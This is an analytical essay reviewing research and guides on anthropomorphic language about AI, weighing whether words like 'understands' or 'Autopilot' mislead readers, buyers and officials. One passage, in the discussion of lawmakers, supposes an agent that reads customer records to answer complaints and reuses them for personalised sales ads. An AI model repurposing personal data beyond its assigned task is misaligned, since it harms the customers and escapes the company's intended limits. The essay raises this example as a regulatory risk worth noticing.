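In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applies McDermott's complaint to the names of tests. Researchers name a benchmark after the skill they hope it measures, and high scores then lead to headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". Rehak's list does not address this problem because it covers words for systems. According to Freire and colleagues, Mitchell also favours deflationary rewrites, such as replacing "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer".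 But the replacement is true even if the system gave the answer only once in twenty attempts. It would be much more useful to write that the system "gives the right answer in 19 of 20 attempts, however one phrases the question", which also avoids human words.

The most detailed guide is an article in the journal *First Monday* by Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender (2026). Glessmer (2026) summarises it in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, a post on a blog about oceanography and teaching. The guide sorts human-like wording into eight categories: cognition, the products of cognition (such as skills), emotion, communication, agency, human roles, names and pronouns, and biological metaphors. It offers no substitutes for emotional wording, and its advice is to leave such wording out.

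Some of the guide's replacements are better than Rehak's. "Image labeling", for "image recognition", avoids the trouble with "detection", because a label can be wrong. "The students used ChatGPT", for "ChatGPT assisted students", changes the verb and also makes people the subject of the sentence. The same change made the benefits example clearer. Other replacements are worse. "Data is used in setting model weights", for "the model consumes data", removes the eating metaphor but doesn't say who used the data, even though the guide wants writers to attribute agency to people. "Probabilistic automation", for "artificial intelligence", leaves out programs that work by fixed logical rules, which Rehak and most textbooks count as AI.

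Inie and colleagues also replace "good at" with "good for", because "good at" suggests that the model has skills. But this changes the meaning, since a model can do a task well without being suitable for it. If a model is good at writing convincing fraud emails, a bank needs to know that, whether or not anyone thinks the model is good for writing them.

An earlier project by the same group shows how a rewrite can remove the human words and keep the error. For an experiment on readers, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) paired human-like product descriptions with plainer versions. One describes a fictional legal program with a "digital brain" that "continually evolves", and the plainer version says its algorithms "continually self-update". If the product is an ordinary trained network, both descriptions are false, because its weights stay fixed in use. The plainer one may mislead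 more people, since it sounds like a technical specification. It also keeps the program's name, JurisDecide.

Mechanical language can be inaccurate in other ways. Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* replaces "recognizes a face" with a description of a program that compares pixels to a reference set and returns the most probable match. Modern face recognition generally uses a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then compares the lists rather than the pixels. The article also describes computers as "crunching numbers", which it concedes is another metaphor.

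Bender and Inie are more hopeful than Rehak about changing established terms. They admit that rephrasing "might feel awkward at first", but argue that people learn language from each other and that persistent use makes odd phrases normal. In June 2026 they followed their essay with a guide, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In a passage quoted by onfocus (2026), they reject "tutor" and "co-creator" because these words describe what a developer might wish to build, and they recommend describing algorithms as tools or products. Glessmer prefers "products", because "tools" makes it easy to forget that companies sell them for profit. Bender and Inie's substitute for "AI agent" is "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". This phrase is unlikely to catch on. It also belongs in Rehak's first class of words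 to avoid, because in everyday English a manipulator is a scheming person.

### Keeping the metaphors

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm*, Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng also think researchers rely too much on human comparisons, but they don't want to abolish them. Using the pronoun score of Cheng and colleagues, they counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above 0. In computational linguistics, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 5% to 11% between 2007 and 2022, and was highest among papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue. Among computer science preprints, it rose from 34% to 40% between January 2023 and December 2024, and was higher among those on language models. The preprint percentages are uncertain because the scale on the accompanying chart stops at 30%, but the text and chart both show a rise.

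Ibrahim and Cheng call for a "both-and" approach because comparing models to people has produced results. Asking a model to "think step by step", as one might ask a pupil, improved its performance on complex tasks. Cheng and colleagues mention a similar benefit from prompts that begin "Imagine you are", and call it a paradox that getting the best out of a language model often means addressing it as a person. An accurate manual for such a system would have to include words normally used for people, because users have to type them.

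The same comparisons can also keep researchers from trying alternatives. Most language models process text in word fragments, partly because this seems natural to people who read words. Ibrahim and Cheng point out that this makes models sensitive to spelling errors and less efficient in some languages than in others. They add that models working on raw bytes, the units in which computers store text, show promise on both problems. In one experiment they cite, examples made of random tokens improved performance as much as step-by-step reasoning did, so the success of the prompt "think step by step" doesn't show that models think as pupils do.

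Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to question the assumption behind a word. Researchers could replace "learning" with "configuration" in every paper and still never think of trying bytes. They could also keep the old word and test whether the comparison holds, which seems a better use of their time. The case for replacing words is stronger for Rehak's main audience, because politicians and newspaper readers can't run that test.

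### The words available to lawmakers

Lawmakers have to write definitions, and often the only words they have ready are ones normally used for people. Osmond and Jego compared eleven official and industry descriptions of AI agents or of AI in general, and found such words in many. They point out that the law already judges officials by their "reasoning" and "judgment", so these terms carry over easily to machines, especially when developers use them in advertising.

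Plainer wording would help in some of these texts. Guidance from the government of New South Wales describes an agent's memory as information that helps it "remember actions, context, and decisions to improve over time". In a standard product, the surrounding software stores old text and inserts it into later prompts. A regulator who thinks the agent itself keeps learning might require a new certificate every year for a model that hasn't changed, and never ask what the software stores about people.

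But Osmond and Jego's preference for mechanical language also leads them to dismiss a reasonable warning. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, wrote that agentic AI might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data". Osmond and Jego object that this treats the program as a sentient employee, and that it could happen only if the developer had failed to restrict access. Suppose a company lets an agent read customer records to answer complaints and also tells it to increase sales. The agent could use the records to write personal advertisements without bypassing any access control. The Supervisor's human wording draws attention to that risk, which is easy to miss when the problem is described as one of access control.

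Osmond and Jego's definition of agentic AI shows how hard it is to choose replacement words. Before they criticise the eleven texts, they propose to define it as an "autonomous computational system" that works by "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". Rehak would strike out most of that. But the EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy", so anyone who reports on the Act has to use the word "autonomy". Lawmakers could keep the word and define it by something an inspector can check, such as which commands a system may carry out without a person's approval.

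## Whether wording changes beliefs, and how the chapter has been received

Choosing better words matters only if the old ones change what people believe and do. Rehak's best example is the 2018 Tesla crash. He guesses that people would have expected less of "Autopilot" if it had been called "assisted driving". The example is strong because the name can lead so directly to harm. "Autopilot" suggests one specific false belief, that the car can manage without supervision, and a driver can act on it within seconds.

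Tesla's "Autopilot" is an odd example for a critique of words that describe machines as if they were human, because an autopilot is a machine. In an aircraft, it holds a course while the crew keeps watch, which is fairly close to what Tesla sold. A driver who stops watching the road probably overrates the system's skill without believing it has a mind. The crash therefore supports avoiding product names that overstate what a system can do, but it is weak evidence that words like "understands" or "decides" mislead officials.

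Researchers could test Rehak's guess about the name by giving drivers identical cars under two names and recording how long they look away from the road. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, ran a simpler experiment with 478 online participants. Some read guidelines for "trustworthy" AI and others read guidelines for "reliable" AI. "Trustworthy" is the more human word, since we trust people partly for their goodwill. After reading the guidelines, all participants judged three driving scenarios and answered eight questions about AI in cars.

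The label made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the AI (3.50 against 3.52 on a five-point scale), their confidence in driving with it, or their willingness to use it. Answers differed significantly on two of the eight questions. The "trustworthy" group more often thought that the technology would be easy to learn and that it cared about people's well-being. The first result barely reached significance, and with eight independent questions there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one would do so by luck. The statistical evidence for the second is stronger, but the guidelines had told this group that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so they may have been repeating what they had just read.

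### Human-like words in an article

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how describing AI in human terms in ordinary reading material affects readers' views of it. They cite an earlier chapter by Rehak (2020) for the concern that such language leads people to overestimate or misunderstand AI. They recruited US residents without a computer science background and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles, and then answered more questions.

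Most of the articles explained either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. The researchers edited these into two versions with the same content. Where the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", the plainer one referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers also had a separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, to check whether one reading session could change anyone's views at all.

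The researchers reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The first hypothesis was that wording makes no difference, and the second was that it shifts answers in either direction, typically by up to about an eighth of the answer scale. A factor of 8 for "no difference" means the data are eight times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. They treated factors below 3 as inconclusive. The table combines the results for language models and recommendation systems.

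| Topic | Bayes factor for "wording makes no difference" | Effect of the warning articles |
|---|---|---|
| The user's responsibility for harm | 6.7 | Little or none |
| The developer's responsibility | 6.4 | Little or none |
| The AI system's responsibility | 7.3 | Inconclusive |
| Humans losing control of AI | 7.1 | Inconclusive |
| AI replacing human workers (six questions combined) | 9.2 | Little or none |
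| How well testing can make AI safe | 8.0 | Less confidence |
| AI's overall effect on society | 8.2 | More negative views |

The six questions about work also counted as separate measures, making thirteen including the combined score. The results for twelve favoured "no difference", and the result for whether AI will match human teachers was inconclusive. On a five-step scale for AI's effect on society, readers of either version about language models became more positive by an average of 0.13 of a step. Readers of the warnings became more negative by an average of 0.40, and the Bayes factor for that change was about 147,000.

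These results count against Rehak, but they don't rule out small effects. When the researchers halved the size of the effect they assumed, the number of measures with clear evidence of no difference fell from seven to two for language models, and from ten to three for recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues point out that even a small shift could matter if a whole population reads such language, and that years of exposure might have a larger effect than a single session.

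One of the inconclusive results for the warning articles probably arose because the researchers asked different questions about losing control before and after the reading. Agreement fell in every group, and least among readers of the warnings, so the later statements may just have been harder to agree with. The comparison between the two wordings avoids this problem because both groups answered the same questions.

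A bigger problem with using the experiment against Rehak is that it measured only opinions that might follow from beliefs about what a program can do. It did not measure the beliefs themselves, such as whether a program understands, keeps learning from its users or would notice an absurd result. One of the opinion questions was whether participants would want AI systems to be children's main teachers in 10 to 20 years. Rehak fears that misleading words will make people accept AI in education, but on this question the evidence again favoured "no difference", by a factor of 5.9.

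The plainer texts also kept some of the words that Rehak would remove, such as "Machine Learning" in one title. The experiment therefore compared texts that used a lot of human-like language with texts that used a little, and a text written entirely in Rehak's vocabulary might have had a different effect.

About 89% of the participants had used a chatbot, so they could compare an article with their own impressions. Wording may have had more influence when Rehak wrote the chapter, before ChatGPT, because most people then knew AI largely from what others said about it.

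Hou and colleagues also tested whether reading human-like descriptions of AI leads people to use such language themselves. Participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. For the texts about language models, the data favoured "no difference" between the two wordings by a factor of 18. For those about recommendation systems, the result was inconclusive. The researchers call the evidence that the warning articles increased such phrases "strong", but its Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

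In this experiment, the content of a text mattered more than its verbs. That fits the benefits office example, where adding the missing facts helped more than swapping words.

### Choosing between products

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* had already tested trust in products, using 954 participants and eight pairs of invented products. In each pair, one product was randomly assigned a human-like description and the other a plainer one. Participants said which product they would trust more for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both. Of 4,985 choices about personal trust, 51% went to the product with the human-like description, statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

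Human-like wording did better for recommender systems and personal assistants, but the plainer description did better for a legal program called Judy. The researchers made many comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Participants also had to pick one product from each pair, and several commented that they distrusted both and had chosen the lesser evil. The experiment can show which description people preferred, but not whether either made them trust a product too much.

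The comments also showed that plainer wording misled a few participants, who didn't realise that it described the same technology. For an assistant that handled email, the researchers had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching", and one participant wrote of trusting it with personal data "more than any AI". For the legal program JurisDecide, they had replaced "neural networks" with "weighted networks", and another participant expected it to be more accurate because it "doesn't use neural networks". Replacing "intelligent" with "automated", as Rehak suggests, could easily cause the same mistake. A buyer who distrusts AI might welcome an "automated" system without realising that it is AI.

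### Who gets the blame

Rehak also worries that saying a computer "acts" blurs human responsibility. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested this with 122 students. The students read about an invented chatbot, Dr. A.I., whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous home cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated how responsible the chatbot, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

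The averages barely differed. The chatbot scored 50 when the story presented it as an agent and 49 when it presented it as an instrument. The company scored 72 and 69, so it was blamed slightly more in the agent version, the opposite of what Rehak would expect. Differences did appear once a statistical model accounted for the students' experience with AI. Only the less experienced students held the chatbot more responsible when the story presented it as an agent.

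Petersen and Almor also conclude from their model that the agent version led students of all experience levels to blame the company less. That is hard to reconcile with the averages. When the effect of wording depends on experience, as it did here, a main effect may describe readers at one level of experience rather than the whole group. Freire and colleagues cite the study as showing that framing influences how people attribute responsibility, but they don't mention how close the averages were. Both versions also ended with the families preparing to sue the company, which may have convinced many readers that it was to blame, whatever the wording.

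An older experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, which Petersen and Almor describe, found a clearer effect. Readers blamed a woman more for a fire when she "toppled the candle" than when "the candle toppled", and another team has since replicated the result. The second wording leaves readers to infer her part, so mentioning people seems to matter for blame. Both versions about Dr. A.I. leave out who at the company approved the chatbot or failed to test it.

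In an experiment in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, some participants read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, while others read about an AI that was the artist. The second group saw the AI as more human-like and assigned it more responsibility. But the two stories differed in who made the picture, which is a much larger change than a different verb.

### Drivers, readers and officials

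People encounter a product name like "Autopilot" in different circumstances from a verb in an article. A driver sees the name every time she uses the feature, usually without an explanation beside it, and has to decide right then whether to watch the road. A reader sees "the model thinks" within several pages of explanation and doesn't have to act on it. So we can't infer from the results of Hou and colleagues that "Autopilot" is harmless, or from a crash involving Autopilot that "thinks" is harmful.

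The audience may matter as well. Petersen and Almor mention two studies of factory robots by Kopp and colleagues. Factory workers saw a robot as more human-like when they read that it was called Paul and "waits patiently" during the lunch break than when they read that it was called UR-5 and was in idle mode. The effect did not appear among technology students, who may have known more about robots, although the two studies also used somewhat different methods.

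Even when a word does make a machine seem more human, people won't necessarily rely on it more. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people were more likely to take ChatGPT's advice if they credited it with more knowledge and reasoning, but not if they credited it with consciousness. This is a correlation, and good advice may itself lead people to credit ChatGPT with knowledge. Still, it suggests that claims of competence, such as "autopilot" or "understands benefit claims", deserve more suspicion than claims of an inner life.

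None of these experiments tested the people Rehak worries about most, officials choosing a system for an office. In the experiments on car labels, articles, product descriptions and blame for Dr. A.I., the participants were students or paid online survey takers, and their answers had no consequences. Officials may be harder to mislead because they can ask specialists and demand test results, or easier because a supplier can repeat the same words for months in brochures, demonstrations and contracts.

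A better test would give procurement staff one of two versions of the same offer for a benefits program. One version would use the word "understands" for how the program handles claims, and the other would describe what it calculates. The staff would decide which checks to require before buying it. If those who read "understands" more often left out human review of rejected claims, Rehak would have strong evidence for his main concern. If both groups asked for the same checks, his case for replacing the word would be much weaker.

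### Ambiguity that pays

Hou and colleagues treat Rehak's worry as a hypothesis to test. LaCroix and colleagues build on it, quoting the chapter's passage on how AI terms lose their context as they spread beyond specialists. They add that speakers can benefit from this loss through glosslighting, which lets them retreat easily to a term's technical sense.

"Agent" is one of their examples. Google describes AI agents as software with "reasoning, planning, and memory" that can make decisions. An engineer asked what this means can answer that a program calls a language model in a loop until some condition is met. "Autopilot", which isn't one of their examples, would work the same way. A company could attract buyers who imagine a car that drives itself, and tell critics that every pilot knows an autopilot needs supervision.

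Rehak's chapter blames both carelessness and self-interest for misleading language but doesn't say how they fit together. LaCroix and colleagues help by calling an ambiguity "strategic" if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, whether or not anyone means to deceive. An impressive term makes a paper look novel, a product stand out and a headline more attractive. A researcher can therefore sincerely spread the same misleading word that a salesman uses deliberately, and appealing to the researcher's conscience will do little to change the rewards.

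LaCroix and colleagues are also stricter than Rehak about the remedy. He objects to using words such as "communication" outside their proper scope "without explanation", which suggests that an explanation would help. They argue that researchers are still responsible for a predictable misreading even if they add scare quotes or footnotes. They cite a paper that uses "thought" and "deception" for language models and says in a footnote that it doesn't mean to imply consciousness. They think the paper could have introduced new terms instead. But new terms have drawbacks too, as shown by the participants who failed to recognise AI under another name.

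The weak point of their argument is the claim that misleading terms "actively" produce exaggerated expectations. They base it on examples and other scholars' analyses, not on an experiment with readers, and the results of Hou and colleagues give it little support. They could answer that hype builds up over years and across many texts, which may well be true but still has to be shown.

Rehak's historical account is also doubtful. He writes that until the 1990s, language describing AI in human terms circulated largely among experts, whose shared assumptions kept it in check. But the public was reading such claims decades earlier. One of the chapter's own footnotes quotes a newspaper report from the late 1950s, which said the US Navy expected a computer to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

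An accusation of glosslighting could also be unfair. Many sciences give ordinary words a technical meaning, and a scientist who explains that meaning when challenged may just be clearing up a misunderstanding. Because glosslighting doesn't require intent, the charge could apply to almost any borrowed word that sounds impressive. A fairer test would consider what else the speaker says. If a company defines "reasoning" as intermediate text but tells hospitals that its product can weigh evidence as a doctor does, its sales pitch depends on the broad meaning, and it should have to show that the product can do this.
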